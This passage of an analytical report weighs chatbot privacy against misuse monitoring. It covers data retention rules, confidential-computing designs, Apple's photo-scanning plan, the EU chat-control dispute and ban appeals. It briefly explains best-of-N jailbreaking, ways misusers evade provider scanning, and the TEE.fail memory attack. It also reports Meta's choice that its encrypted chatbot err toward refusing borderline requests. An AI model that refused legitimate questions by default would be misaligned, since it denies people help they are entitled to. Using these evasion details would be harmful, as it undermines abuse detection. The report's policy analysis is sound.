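Data protection law also supports exempting business customers, but it doesn't settle the matter. Under European law, a business that collects personal data must limit what its suppliers do with it, and it is harder to justify using a supplier that reads the data for its own purposes. In the United States, the health privacy law HIPAA restricts what hospitals and their suppliers may do with patients' records. In January, OpenAI (2026) made zero data retention or Modified Abuse Monitoring a condition of using its API for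 such records. But Anthropic offers hospitals an arrangement under which it can retain data with encryption, access controls and audit logs. If that arrangement is lawful, zero retention is only one way to handle patients' records as carefully as the law requires.

A business customer has signed a contract, and the provider knows who it is. OpenAI makes customers with zero data retention responsible for ensuring that their users follow its rules, and for any reporting that the law requires. A bank already monitors its staff for fraud and has a compliance department to handle what it finds, but a writing app may have three employees and no procedure for dealing with a user who seems to be planning a murder. Approval for an exemption should therefore depend on whether the customer can carry out these duties. A provider could test this by asking who would read an alert at the weekend.

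### The 30-day rule for Anthropic's strongest models

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic withdrew zero data retention for its most capable models, starting with two in what it calls the Mythos class, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable is the version for general use, with extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. To use either model, customers had to accept 30-day storage of their prompts and answers, even if they reached Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. On Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, the stored data stays with the cloud company. By November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* listed six models.

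Anthropic's reason was that it needed to spot attacks spread over many requests, such as the best-of-N jailbreaking described earlier. If a classifier has a 1% chance of flagging each of 300 versions of a forbidden request, it will flag about three. A provider that has kept the text can look back at the other 297 and recognise the attack, instead of seeing only three odd requests.

Stored classifier results would help detect that attack, since 300 slightly suspicious results in an hour are suspicious as a group. They help less when each request is innocent on its own. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, described to reporters a case in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or security tools in another. Defenders ask the same questions every day, so the provider would need the text of the conversations to notice that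 both concern the same company.

Customers were angry, and one consultant told Forlini (2026), in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, that many companies had an "almost allergic reaction". The consultant spoke anonymously because his firm works closely with Anthropic. Within a day of the launch, Microsoft restricted its own employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the rule, according to a Verge report relayed by Reuters. Microsoft was concerned that a rival company could see flagged material during an investigation, according to Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees*.

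*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that many businesses refused to use Fable 5. It also reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on unpublished puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on the model because Anthropic would have kept the questions. Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms, made Fable 5 optional. Its *Extended AI Features* tells customers that the model comes without zero data retention and with human review.

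Some of the loudest critics had a commercial interest. In July, the chief executives of Microsoft and Palantir, which would both gain if customers bought AI through them, warned businesses that AI companies could absorb their know-how. Their warning also went beyond the rule, because Anthropic says it has never trained on business customers' data without explicit permission. The objection that stored text can leak and that a court can demand it holds even for customers who trust Anthropic.

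Anthropic had predicted in an August risk report that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't follow, but called it "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". Companies rarely volunteer policies that they expect will drive customers away, which makes the safety reason more believable. That doesn't show that the rule works, and Anthropic hasn't published how many attacks it caught only because it had kept the text.

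Under the rule, no Anthropic employee can open the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in controlled circumstances, such as after a conversation is flagged, and a log that the reviewers can't alter records each access. Consumers would benefit from the same log.

### Alerts without the text

OpenAI saw a chance to attract Anthropic's customers. On 19 August, it promised to keep offering zero data retention for its most advanced models and previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related requests. The customer keeps the text on its own systems, or OpenAI stores it encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems examine the text and send OpenAI the category and severity of any problem. The customer gets the full alert and can share the text if it wants to appeal. OpenAI began introducing the system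 on 22 September, according to Convective.

In its developer documentation, OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention from particular customers for particular models after giving written notice. It may then keep their text in encrypted logs that staff don't read unless the law requires it. It may also keep flagged text and have people read it if it considers this necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. OpenAI can apply these rules to individual customers, whereas Anthropic applied a similar rule to everyone at once. OpenAI's approach spares most customers, but a bank can't know in advance whether its exemption will last.

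Anthropic then announced its own scheme. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says the company consulted more than 100 customers, including large American banks. Under the scheme, a customer can keep the 30 days of data in its own cloud account, where Anthropic's software scans it for signs of cyberattacks, work on biological weapons and stolen passwords. Flags go to the customer's own staff, and no Anthropic employee has to read anything. Until the scheme is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero data retention for their own internal work. The application page, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, warns that applying doesn't guarantee access.

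The DeepLearning.AI article fairly criticizes both schemes because preventing a company's employees from seeing text doesn't prevent its systems from reading it. Scanning software has to read the text wherever it is stored, so the customer still has to trust whoever wrote the software. When the article appeared, neither company had explained in detail how its system worked or published an independent audit of the design.

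Sending flags to the customer works very well for some kinds of misuse. If a thief is using a bank's stolen password, or an employee is misusing the account, the bank wants to know and can cut off access within minutes. But if the customer itself is responsible for the misuse, the flag goes to the people breaking the rules.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military

In August 2025, The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud platform. Three months earlier, Microsoft had said that its own reviews had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza.

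Microsoft opened a new inquiry, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit within Israel's defence ministry. Smith said the investigators had not looked at the ministry's content, in keeping with Microsoft's promises to its customers. They had worked from Microsoft's own business records, such as accounts, internal documents and staff messages. These records supported parts of the press reports, including that the ministry used AI services and storage in the Netherlands.

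The records could show how much storage a customer was using, but not whose voices were stored there. Journalists and their sources supplied that information, and Smith acknowledged that their reporting had drawn on information Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments. Without a leak, Microsoft might never have investigated that unit or cut it off.

The case involved stored phone calls, not chatbot conversations, but it weakens the argument that an identified customer can take responsibility for its users. Microsoft knew who this customer was. If a similar unit used a chatbot under Anthropic's new scheme, the misuse flags would go to the unit itself.

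Reading the files would also have done harm. Microsoft's staff would have intruded on Palestinians a second time by listening to their private calls, and other governments would have wondered whether Microsoft would read their files too. A better remedy would be a term in the original contract that lets an outside investigator examine a customer's content when there is strong evidence of serious abuse. Some governments would refuse to sign, and a provider could then decline to sell them its most capable models, though it would lose some very large contracts.

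### Privacy for those who can negotiate

Business accounts aren't obviously safer than consumer ones. Anthropic has seen attackers use business customers' stolen credentials, and a business account can send far more requests than a person could type. For cyberattacks, the main reason for the new rules, an unmonitored business account may well be more dangerous than a consumer one.

The exemptions also depend on bargaining power. A hospital can get zero data retention for its therapists' notes, but a therapist in private practice who types the same notes into a Claude Pro account can't, although the patients have the same right to secrecy. She could apply for a business arrangement, but she would need software that connects to the API and a sales team willing to take on a single customer. Providers could fix this fairly easily by offering a plan with zero data retention to lawyers, doctors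 and therapists who prove they are licensed.

The novelist has no licence to show, so her best available protection is to run a model on her own computer. Forlini found that companies are also moving towards open models they can run on equipment they control, even though this takes more expertise and can mean giving up the best performance. Providers can no longer screen the conversations of customers who leave, so a rule that drives away careful banks may reduce how much misuse anyone can see.

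### The employer as reader

An exemption may only shift the monitoring of employees' conversations from the provider to the employer. Anthropic's Compliance API gives employers a record of activity going back six years. It also stores transcripts of some sessions run on workers' own machines, for six years unless the employer sets a different period. Workers may therefore leave a much longer record at the office than on a personal account, where deleted chats disappear after 30 days. Zero data retention does protect workers here, because the API doesn't capture local sessions under that arrangement.

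Under business terms that OpenAI changed in July 2026, staff on an enterprise account no longer have sole control over who sees their conversations or whether those conversations are deleted, according to ConductAtlas.

Two surveys suggest that workers would dislike employers reading their chatbot conversations, though neither asked about it directly. In a Pew Research Center survey of about 11,000 US adults in December 2022, 81% thought workers would feel inappropriately watched if employers used AI to monitor them, and about half opposed using AI to record what people do on their work computers. The American Psychological Association found in 2023 that 56% of workers whose employers monitored them felt tense or stressed at work, compared with 40% of other workers, though stressful workplaces may monitor more.

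Having an employer read a conversation can also be worse than having a stranger read it. A reviewer at Anthropic who sees a question about panic attacks will probably never meet the person who asked it, but that person's manager may be deciding whether to promote them. Employers do have good reasons to look for stolen passwords and leaked client files. They could limit themselves to those by letting only the security team, not managers, open flagged conversations, and by telling staff plainly not to ask the work chatbot about their health.

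## Scanning when conversations are encrypted

End-to-end encryption would protect chatbot conversations from courts, thieves and employees, but it suits AI poorly because a model has to read a question to answer it, whereas Signal and WhatsApp only have to deliver messages.

Homomorphic encryption could in theory solve this. It lets a computer work on encrypted data and produce an encrypted answer without decrypting either. Proton, the Swiss company that runs the chatbot Lumo, calls it the most promising technique for fully encrypted AI, but notes that a reply has taken more than a day in experiments.

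Companies that want to offer private AI have mostly settled on a compromise in which the model reads the text inside a machine that the company is not supposed to be able to see into.

### Checking the server first

This kind of protected hardware is called a trusted execution environment. The processor encrypts part of the server's memory so that the rest of the machine, its administrators and its owner can't read it. The owner could still install software inside the protected area that copies every message out, so the user's device checks the software before sending anything.

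Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, updated October 2026) explains the procedure. Suppose the novelist uses Private Processing to ask Meta's AI about her poisoned village squire.

1. Her phone obtains an anonymous credential, which proves that it has a genuine copy of WhatsApp without revealing whose.
2. The phone contacts Meta through a relay run by another company, currently Fastly. The relay removes her internet address, so Meta picks a server without knowing who will use it.
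3. The phone sends the server a random number. The server's AMD processor returns a signed report, called an attestation, with fingerprints of the software the machine has loaded. The report is tied to the random number, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
4. The phone checks the signature against an AMD key built into the app. It also checks that Cloudflare, which keeps a log of approved software for Meta, has signed a record of the same fingerprints. If either check fails, the phone sends nothing.
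5. If both succeed, the phone sends the question, encrypted with a key that only the phone and that server hold.
6. The model reads the question in protected memory and replies. The server keeps nothing, so the phone has to send the whole conversation again with her next message.

The first two steps make it hard to target one person. A dishonest employee who wanted to read the novelist's messages couldn't direct her phone to a doctored server, so they would have to compromise the whole system.

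Attestation proves which software is running, but someone still has to check that the software is harmless. Meta commits to giving eligible researchers the programs that run inside the system, but not the AI models or their standing instructions. These researchers can therefore check whether the system has a way to send messages out, but not everything the model has been told to do with those messages.

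### What the provider still sees

Some information leaves the protected area by design. When a question needs recent facts, the model writes a web search and sends it unencrypted to Meta's ordinary systems, which pass it to a search engine. Meta does not link the search to the user's identity, limits it to 100 characters and allows up to five per prompt. Users can see the exact wording and turn searching off. However, a search within the 100-character limit can still reveal a sensitive subject, such as "heart tablets mistaken for natural death 1930s post-mortem".

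Meta also receives statistics on the machines' workload, as well as log entries that its engineers have approved in advance as free of personal content. With some features, the phone sends messages directly to a server once one has been chosen, which may reveal the user's IP address to Meta but not the content of the messages.

The user has to trust the chip makers too. Meta considers its system unable to defend against attacks that require their collusion. A commenter quoted in InfoQ's (2025) report on Google's version of the technology objected that the manufacturer holds the keys and could be compelled to share access.

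Physical access is a harder problem. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to read memory traffic on protected Intel and AMD servers. The attacker needs access to the machine itself, which is easiest for the company that owns the data centre. Meta also acknowledges that the memory on its Nvidia graphics chips is unencrypted, as are the links between those chips when a model needs several of them. It relies partly on the difficulty of tapping such fast connections. Any guarantee against Meta itself therefore depends partly on Meta's own physical security.

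The outside log has also raised doubts. TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* reports that the security firm Secorizon examined 40 sections of it in May 2026. Thirty were still at their first entry number and ten had never been started. Meta's white paper says the number goes up with every signature and that the basic server software changes weekly, so at least some of those sections should have had higher numbers. TechRepublic rightly adds that this doesn't show Meta could read anyone's conversations. It does suggest that the log may have provided little public verification for a while.

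### Five private AI systems

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for a phone. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* requires the system to use personal data only to fulfil the user's request. The system has no remote login for administrators, according to a passage quoted by Gruber (2024). Apple also promised to publish the software image of every production build, which 9to5Mac said went further than anyone had gone before. The security firm Trail of Bits thought the design far better than many others, but noted in *PCC* (2024) that Apple could keep its promise to retain no data only if it didn't use the system for training.

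In 2026 Apple began running part of the service on Google's cloud, with Nvidia and Intel chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a safeguard against dishonest manufacturers. For components that could leak data if tampered with, the attestation depends on at least two independent vendors, so one dishonest chip maker could not defeat it alone. Apple also keeps a tamper-evident list of every Google machine in the system. Apple was still phasing in the full set of protections over the summer.

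Google's system, Private AI Compute, provides features on Pixel phones. It runs partly on AMD's protected hardware and partly on Google's AI chips, for which Google built an equivalent enclave. Before a phone connects, attestation confirms that the server isn't malicious (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The auditor NCC Group found that the design met privacy and security guidelines, according to InfoQ. Google both makes the AI chips and runs the servers, so a user who distrusts Google gets less reassurance from these chips than from chips made by another company.

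Confer, a chatbot from Signal's creator Moxie Marlinspike, is entirely open source, including its models. Users can verify cryptographically that the server is running the published code. *Signal creator Moxie Marlinspike wants to do for AI what he did* (Goodin, 2026), an Ars Technica article, reports strong assurances that neither the operator nor the police can read users' data.

In Lumo, by contrast, the phone encrypts each message for Proton's AI server, which decrypts it, answers, and keeps no log. The app then encrypts the saved history with keys that depend on the user's password, so Proton can't open it later. This protects old chats very well against theft and court orders. But while the model is answering, the text is readable on a server that Proton controls, and the user's device can't check what else that server does. A post on Proton's feedback site, *Implement TEE-Based Confidential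 Computing for Lumo Inference*, criticises this gap and asks the company to adopt protected hardware.

| System | What the user's device can check | What happens to misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | The server runs software that Apple has approved and published | None of Apple's five core requirements deals with misuse |
| Meta's Private Processing | The server runs software recorded in Cloudflare's log | Classifiers run inside, and Meta does not learn their results |
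| Google's Private AI Compute | The server passes attestation | Google promises that only the user can access the data, which rules out human review |
| Confer | The server runs the published code | The operator can't read conversations, which leaves refusals by the model |
| Proton's Lumo | Nothing about the server's software | Proton's account of the design includes no misuse check, and no log remains to review |

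Misuse is less of a concern for Apple and Google, because much of their systems' work is summarising recordings or helping with tasks on a phone. It is a bigger concern for Meta, which in May 2026 launched Incognito Chat, a general chatbot inside WhatsApp that runs on Private Processing. The announcement, *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI*, says that not even Meta can read the conversations. According to Quartz (2026), they disappear when the user closes the chat.

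Meta's white paper shows how a company can screen such conversations without reading them. Some of the models inside the protected area classify the user's messages. Meta hides even the volume of traffic to and from these classifiers, because an engineer might be able to infer their decisions from it. A classifier can therefore change the chatbot's answer but can't report the user. Will Cathcart, who runs WhatsApp, told the BBC (in a report republished by MyJoyOnline) that the chatbot would err on the side of refusing requests that could be taken as harmful or illegal, and would handle only text at first.

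Meta can't follow up on suspicious questions under this arrangement, so it has good reason to make the model refuse more of them. A novelist asking about poison would have complete privacy but get fewer answers.

### OpenAI's plan

In August 2025, Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI was "very serious" about adding encryption to ChatGPT. Encryption would probably start with temporary chats, but there was no timeline, according to Axios' *OpenAI weighs encryption for temporary chats* (2025). A month later, OpenAI's *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* said the company was developing features to keep data private even from its own employees.

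The fullest version came on 12 November 2025, during the fight over 20 million chat logs. In OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025), its security chief, Dane Stuckey, said the long-term plan included client-side encryption, which happens on the user's device, for messages with ChatGPT. Fully automated systems would look for safety problems. Only the gravest cases, such as when someone's life was in danger or a user was planning violence or a cyberattack, might go to "a small, highly vetted team of human reviewers". Stuckey promised more details "in the very near future".

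The following October, ChatGPT users received a PIN lock for private chats. Locked chats disappear from the ordinary history and from search, and opening them takes a four-digit code. Fortune reported in *ChatGPT now lets you lock private chats with a PIN* (Tronco, 2026) that the feature doesn't add end-to-end encryption or change how long OpenAI keeps a chat or whether it can train on it. If users forget the PIN, they lose the locked chats, and OpenAI's support staff can't recover them. OpenAI can still read locked chats, although users could easily assume it can't because its support staff can't recover them. OpenAI may also still keep temporary chats, which Altman expected to encrypt first, for up to 30 days.

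OpenAI's Private Safety Processing can look for misuse in business customers' text that is encrypted with their own keys. It does not extend to consumer plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

OpenAI hasn't explained the delay, but there are several plausible reasons. *AI privilege and ChatGPT encryption*, a blog post on the plan, points out that a company without access to conversations would find it harder to train models, remember users and sell some kinds of advertising. OpenAI began testing personalised ads three months after Stuckey's announcement. The shooting in Tumbler Ridge happened that same month, and OpenAI then came under pressure to report more users, which would have made a plan to see less of their conversations very hard to defend.

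### If a flag can release the text

Under the November plan, software would check every conversation and could show a few to a person. Since someone other than the endpoints could then read the text, this isn't end-to-end encryption in the usual sense, and a company that called it that would mislead its customers. The system could still be far more private than ChatGPT is today.

How much more the encryption would protect users depends mainly on the error rate. Tronco gives OpenAI's latest figure for ChatGPT as 1.2 billion weekly users. Suppose each has one conversation a week and the system wrongly releases one harmless conversation in a million. Reviewers would then receive about 1,200 harmless conversations a week, and a given user would have roughly a one in 19,000 chance each year of having one read. Employees, thieves and the newspapers' lawyers would be unable to read any conversation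 the system didn't release. With the false-flag rate of 0.1% assumed earlier, the system would release 1.2 million harmless conversations a week, and the encryption would be much less useful.

A provider should do as much checking as it can before anything leaves the protected area. A second, slower model can reread every flagged conversation there without reducing privacy, because nobody learns about the flags it dismisses. Only conversations that both models flag would go to a reviewer.

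Users also need to know that the provider can't secretly broaden the rule for releasing text. A small change to its instructions could make a system built to release threats of murder release discussions of abortion too. Attestation partly helps, because the provider can put the release rule in the public log with the rest of the software. Meta already logs a fingerprint of the thresholds for its integrity checks, which should reveal that they have changed, but not how. Publishing the rule itself would let people study how to evade it, while keeping it secret would leave users to trust the provider about what it contains. A sensible compromise is to show the full rule to independent auditors and publish the categories it covers.

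The provider could also limit the hardware to releasing, say, 500 conversations a day, whatever the classifier finds. Phones could verify the limit before connecting. Mass surveillance would then require a visible change to the software. However, pranksters could use up the day's allowance with fake threats, and a real one might have to wait.

The post on OpenAI's plan argues that a company can't hand over conversations it can't read, but that a court or legislature might order it to weaken the protection for future ones. It therefore argues that technical protection will need legal protection to last. A published log would at least make it hard for a company to obey such an order in secret.

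A provider can release only a label instead of the text, as OpenAI does for businesses. This works well enough for closing accounts, since a banned user who wants to appeal can choose to hand over the conversation. But it would not help prevent a murder, because police could do little with a report that an unnamed person had triggered the category "violence, severe". They would also need the user's name and the text itself, so a system with Meta's anonymous routing would need a way to undo the anonymity.

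The strictest design, which releases nothing, can also harm people. If Jesse Van Rootselaar had used a chatbot like Incognito Chat, reviewers would not have seen the conversations, staff would not have debated calling the police, and the families would have no logs to take to court. Woodward, a computer security expert interviewed by the BBC, thought people's questions to an AI should stay private, but worried that nobody could hold the company accountable for the answers. If a chatbot encouraged someone to commit suicide and the messages vanished, there would be no evidence. The company would avoid both embarrassment and the duty to look. US law requires a company to report child sexual abuse material it becomes aware of, but a company that can't see conversations will become aware of very little of it.

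One remedy is to let users keep the evidence. WhatsApp already lets people record and export what they have sent to Private Processing, along with the attestation details, but the feature is off by default. A bereaved family could use such a record if it were still on the phone. Most families won't find one, because few people turn on such an obscure setting.

### Apple's plan to scan photos

The best-known attempt to combine encryption with a conditional release involved photographs rather than chatbot conversations. On 5 August 2021, Apple announced that iPhones would check photographs for known child sexual abuse images before uploading them to iCloud. This is client-side scanning, in which the user's device examines the content before encrypting or sending it.

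Under Apple's design, the phone would compute a fingerprint of each photo and compare it with a list supplied by child protection organisations. It would attach the result to the upload as an encrypted "safety voucher", which neither the user nor Apple could read. Once an account had about 30 matches, Apple could decrypt the vouchers for the matching photos. Employees would look at small versions of those photos and, if they confirmed the matches, close the account and report it to NCMEC. Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging a given account at less than one in a trillion per year.

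Critics objected to the system's purpose, though they accepted that its cryptography was clever. More than 90 civil society groups asked Apple to drop the plan because they feared that governments would demand that it scan for other images, such as protest posters or religious pictures. Apple said it would refuse, and that it would use only fingerprints supplied by at least two organisations in different countries, but users could not inspect the list. Within two weeks, outside developers had extracted the fingerprinting program from iPhones and produced pairs of unrelated pictures with the same fingerprint. Apple replied that the final version would differ and that a second check on its servers would catch such false matches.

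*Bugs in Our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson, Bellovin and colleagues, 2021) makes two general arguments against scanning on the device. It gives the company access to material that people have never shared with anyone, and it puts the scanning program in the hands of the people it is meant to catch, who can take it apart. Apple postponed its plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022, when it announced that users could encrypt their iCloud photos end to end.

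Some of these objections are weaker for chatbots. Users have already chosen to send their words to a server, so a check inside protected hardware there examines nothing they haven't already sent, and they can't take the checking program apart. The objection about the list still applies in full. Apple's threshold would also work less well for chatbots. Waiting for 30 matches protects innocent people from stray errors and still catches collectors of abuse images, who tend to have many, but someone planning a murder might mention it only once.

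Client-side scanning has since come back in a milder form. WhatsApp can now look for scams on the user's phone, and Meta's engineers have published the model's weights so that outsiders can verify that it looks for nothing else. Meta can't send a special version to one person, because every version has to appear on a public ledger first. These measures answer two of the main complaints about Apple's plan. Users also have much less reason to object to scanning for scams that target them than to scanning for evidence against them.

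### The European dispute

European governments have argued about the same question since May 2022, when the European Commission proposed a law against online child abuse. The law would have let authorities order messaging services to search private messages, including encrypted ones, for known and new abuse images and for attempts to groom children. Opponents call the proposal "chat control". Since nobody can search an end-to-end encrypted message in transit, such an order would in practice have meant client-side scanning.

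The European Parliament voted in November 2023 to exclude end-to-end encrypted messages and to limit searches to people or groups under reasonable suspicion. Denmark, which chaired the member states' talks in the autumn of 2025, tried to keep compulsory scanning but withdrew the idea after Germany opposed it. On 26 November 2025, the member states agreed on a version without compulsory scanning. Companies could keep scanning voluntarily, and the Commission would later review whether compulsory detection was needed.

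At the end of 2025, neither Parliament nor the member states wanted to force companies to scan encrypted messages, but they still had to negotiate a common text. They disagreed about voluntary scanning, which depended on a temporary exemption from EU privacy rules that ran to 3 April 2026. Parliament wanted to restrict it much more tightly than the member states did. Critics also feared that the member states' version would bring back mandatory scanning indirectly, by requiring services to take "all appropriate" steps to reduce risk.

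The proposal concerns messages between people, and a chatbot company probably doesn't need that exemption, because it is one of the parties to the conversation. But the dispute shows how a legislature might treat encrypted AI. Three and a half years of argument about images that nearly everyone agrees are illegal ended without a majority for compulsory scanning. A law requiring companies to search encrypted chatbot conversations for signs of dangerous intentions would presumably be even more difficult to pass, because such intentions are much harder to define.

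### Where misusers go

If mainstream chatbots scan conversations and others don't, people with something to hide can go elsewhere. They may run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on their own computer, where no provider sees their conversations. Or they may buy access to a commercial model from an illegal reseller. If enough of them leave, scanning will mostly intrude on innocent people.

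The evidence that this happens is patchy. Clio revealed accounts reselling access to Claude, and Anthropic has seen attackers use business customers' stolen credentials, so some people reach commercial models through someone else's account. Forlini found companies moving towards open models on equipment they control, but they were doing so to protect their data. Criminals who do the same leave no record with any provider, so providers can't count them in their threat reports.

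Even a confirmed case wouldn't show the misuser's motive, since they may have left a big provider to avoid scanning, been banned, or never been a customer. Price may matter too, because an automated attack sends many requests and an open model can be cheap to run. Showing that scanning drives people away would require comparing misuse before and after a provider tightened its checks, both on its own service and elsewhere. Anthropic's change of June 2026, when it began keeping business customers' text for its strongest models, would be a good case to study.

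The two routes also differ in what the provider can still see. When someone runs an open model on a private machine, the provider can't see the conversation at all. With resold access, the text still passes through the provider's systems, and its classifiers can still block an answer or flag a pattern. But the provider can't tell who the customer is, because many buyers share one account or use a stolen one. Resale is therefore a reason to check accounts better rather than to give up on scanning.

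Displacement is probably strongest among organised criminals, who have money, skills and a reason to plan ahead. It seems much weaker among violent or desperate people. The Brazilian farmer kept writing to ChatGPT, and Van Rootselaar went back to it after a ban. Neither case proves that such people never go elsewhere, since nobody hears about those who do.

Encrypted chatbots could change this, because they make leaving easy. Running a good model at home requires an expensive computer and some patience, whereas using Confer or Incognito Chat only requires an app. A provider that offers an encrypted service has to consider what an attacker could do with it that they couldn't do with a free model on a laptop. Encrypting conversations about health, grief or a failing marriage gives an attacker hardly anything extra and gives users much more privacy. But an attacker may gain a great deal from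 an encrypted agent powerful enough to search thousands of computer systems for weaknesses overnight. The provider could fully encrypt the personal conversations and offer the agent only to customers who accept monitoring. The novelist could then discuss her plot in private, though the model might still refuse to talk about poison.

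## Telling users and hearing appeals

A provider that can read conversations has to decide how much to tell users about it and how to help those it bans by mistake. The ChatGPT users in Tran and colleagues' experiment found data sharing less appropriate when nobody had told them about it.

### Two studies of what companies disclose

King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, examined the privacy documents of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Stanford team started from each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025 and followed the links to anything about its chatbot. They also opened new accounts to see what each company showed new users. They labelled the resulting 28 documents by hand, and a second team member checked each person's work.

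The study is mainly about training, but it also shows how hard it is to find out about safety review. Nearly every company described some practices only in secondary documents, and the team had to work through six of these for OpenAI. Most companies email customers about substantial changes to the main policy but not to the secondary documents, so a user could miss a new rule on human review. California law requires a privacy policy to be comprehensive, and King and colleagues question whether spreading the information across several documents complies.

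They also conclude that all six developers appear to keep some chats indefinitely, mostly for safety investigations or quality checks. Their table, however, lists Anthropic, Google and Microsoft as not doing so. The table may describe ordinary chats while the text describes the exceptions, but a reader could easily misunderstand either.

*You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) looks more closely at who can read conversations, comparing ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek using policies, help pages and screenshots collected between 1 and 23 February 2026. Where a company's documents were unclear, Christakis recorded the ambiguity as a finding. This method can establish only what companies disclose, not what they do.

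Google is the most open about human review, telling Gemini users not to enter anything "you wouldn't want a reviewer to see". This warning comes from Google's Privacy Hub, which many users will never open, though Christakis treats it as part of the interface. The other companies rely on help pages and policies. DeepSeek is the vaguest, saying little more than that authorised staff may have access when necessary.

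The companies tend to say that people review a limited number of chats, but they rarely explain what leads to a review, and users typically can't find out afterwards whether their own chats were reviewed. Christakis also cites an analysis by NordVPN, which sells privacy software, of who or what might gain access to a ChatGPT conversation: employees, contractors, classifiers, the administrators of business accounts, cloud companies and police with valid legal authority.

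### Five questions

Someone deciding whether to tell a chatbot about a frightening thought needs to know what the software looks for, whether people read conversations, what would make the company call the police, how long it keeps records and how to challenge a mistake. The table lists the three largest American providers' public statements on each question.

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google (Gemini) |
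|---|---|---|---|
| What does the software look for? | Breaches of its published rules | Breaches of its published rules, with classifiers for specific kinds of harm | Threats to safety and security, described broadly |
| Do people read conversations? | Yes, staff and contractors | Yes, designated safety staff | Yes, with a plain warning |
| What leads to a report? | Child sexual abuse material; an imminent and credible risk to others | Child sexual abuse material; the test for violence is unclear | Child sexual abuse material; the emergency policy covers requests from agencies |
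| How long do records last? | Deleted chats, up to 30 days; no limit given for content kept after a ban | Flagged text, up to 2 years; scores, up to 7 years | Reviewed chats, up to 3 years |
| How can a user appeal a ban? | Through a link in the notice or a web form | Through a form, after logging in to the banned account | Through Google's general process for disabled accounts |

OpenAI answers most of these questions, but across several pages. *Transparency & content moderation*, the obvious page to check, was updated in May 2026 and covers detection tools, human review, penalties and appeals. It doesn't mention the police or how long OpenAI keeps records. The test for police referrals is in an April 2026 post, and the retention periods are on another help page.

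Each company could copy the others' clearest answers, and one page with five short answers would be enough. Christakis recommends a standard notice in the chatbot itself, covering human review and how long the provider keeps reviewed chats. It could be as short as this: "Software checks chats for signs of serious harm. Our staff may read a chat it flags, and in rare cases we tell the police. We may keep flagged chats after you delete them." OpenAI surprised its users in August 2025, and a provider that put this notice on the first screen would also avoid doing the same.

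### After a flag or a ban

Users usually learn of a problem only when they receive a warning or a ban. OpenAI says it "may" notify users of a penalty and its reasons, but doesn't promise to. According to OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?*, users can appeal a warning, which is meant as a chance to change course before the company restricts or closes the account. OpenAI advises them to use "clear and policy-compliant prompts", which won't help a novelist who has asked 40 questions about poison and doesn't know which one led to the warning.

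Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* explains that warnings to API customers depend on violations across the whole account. A writing app with thousands of users could therefore get a warning because of a few of them, and would have to work out which ones.

OpenAI asks users who appeal a ban for their account and organisation IDs and any relevant context. Most of the other details it requests, such as the dates of a suspected break-in and the last four digits of a payment card, are for people whose accounts have been hacked. The novelist can explain herself only under "relevant context".

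Anthropic lets banned users log in to appeal, export their data or delete the account, though it may restrict the export depending on the violation. This is much better than what happened to the father in San Francisco, who lost years of family photographs. In its instructions, neither company promises a reply by a certain date or a reviewer who had no part in the original decision. Anthropic warns that replies are taking longer than usual.

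A useful ban notice would include the rule, the date and subject of the conversation, and whether a person had read it. "We closed your account over a conversation on 3 May about obtaining a poison" gives the novelist something to answer. The provider should leave out the details if they could endanger a child or warn someone the police are investigating. Someone other than the first reviewer should decide the appeal, with access to the whole conversation.

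### How often bans are reversed

Anthropic publishes its totals for bans, appeals and reversals. The latest figures, for the first half of 2026, are far higher than any before.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
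| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Bans rose nearly eightfold between the last two periods, and reversals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic doesn't break down bans by reason, so the increase could come from mass-produced fake accounts, users in unsupported countries, stricter classifiers or something else. The rows may not be fully comparable, because Anthropic's reports for 2024 and early 2025 described bans for breaking its usage policy, and later reports added breaches of its terms of service and its rules on supported regions.

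The higher success rate is worrying, though it could be due to more generous reviewers as well as more mistakes. If 11% of the 11.4 million bans were mistakes, Anthropic would have wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts in six months. The true figure is probably lower, because people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal. Only about 3.5% of banned users appealed, so Anthropic could get a much better estimate by having staff recheck a random sample of the bans that weren't appealed.

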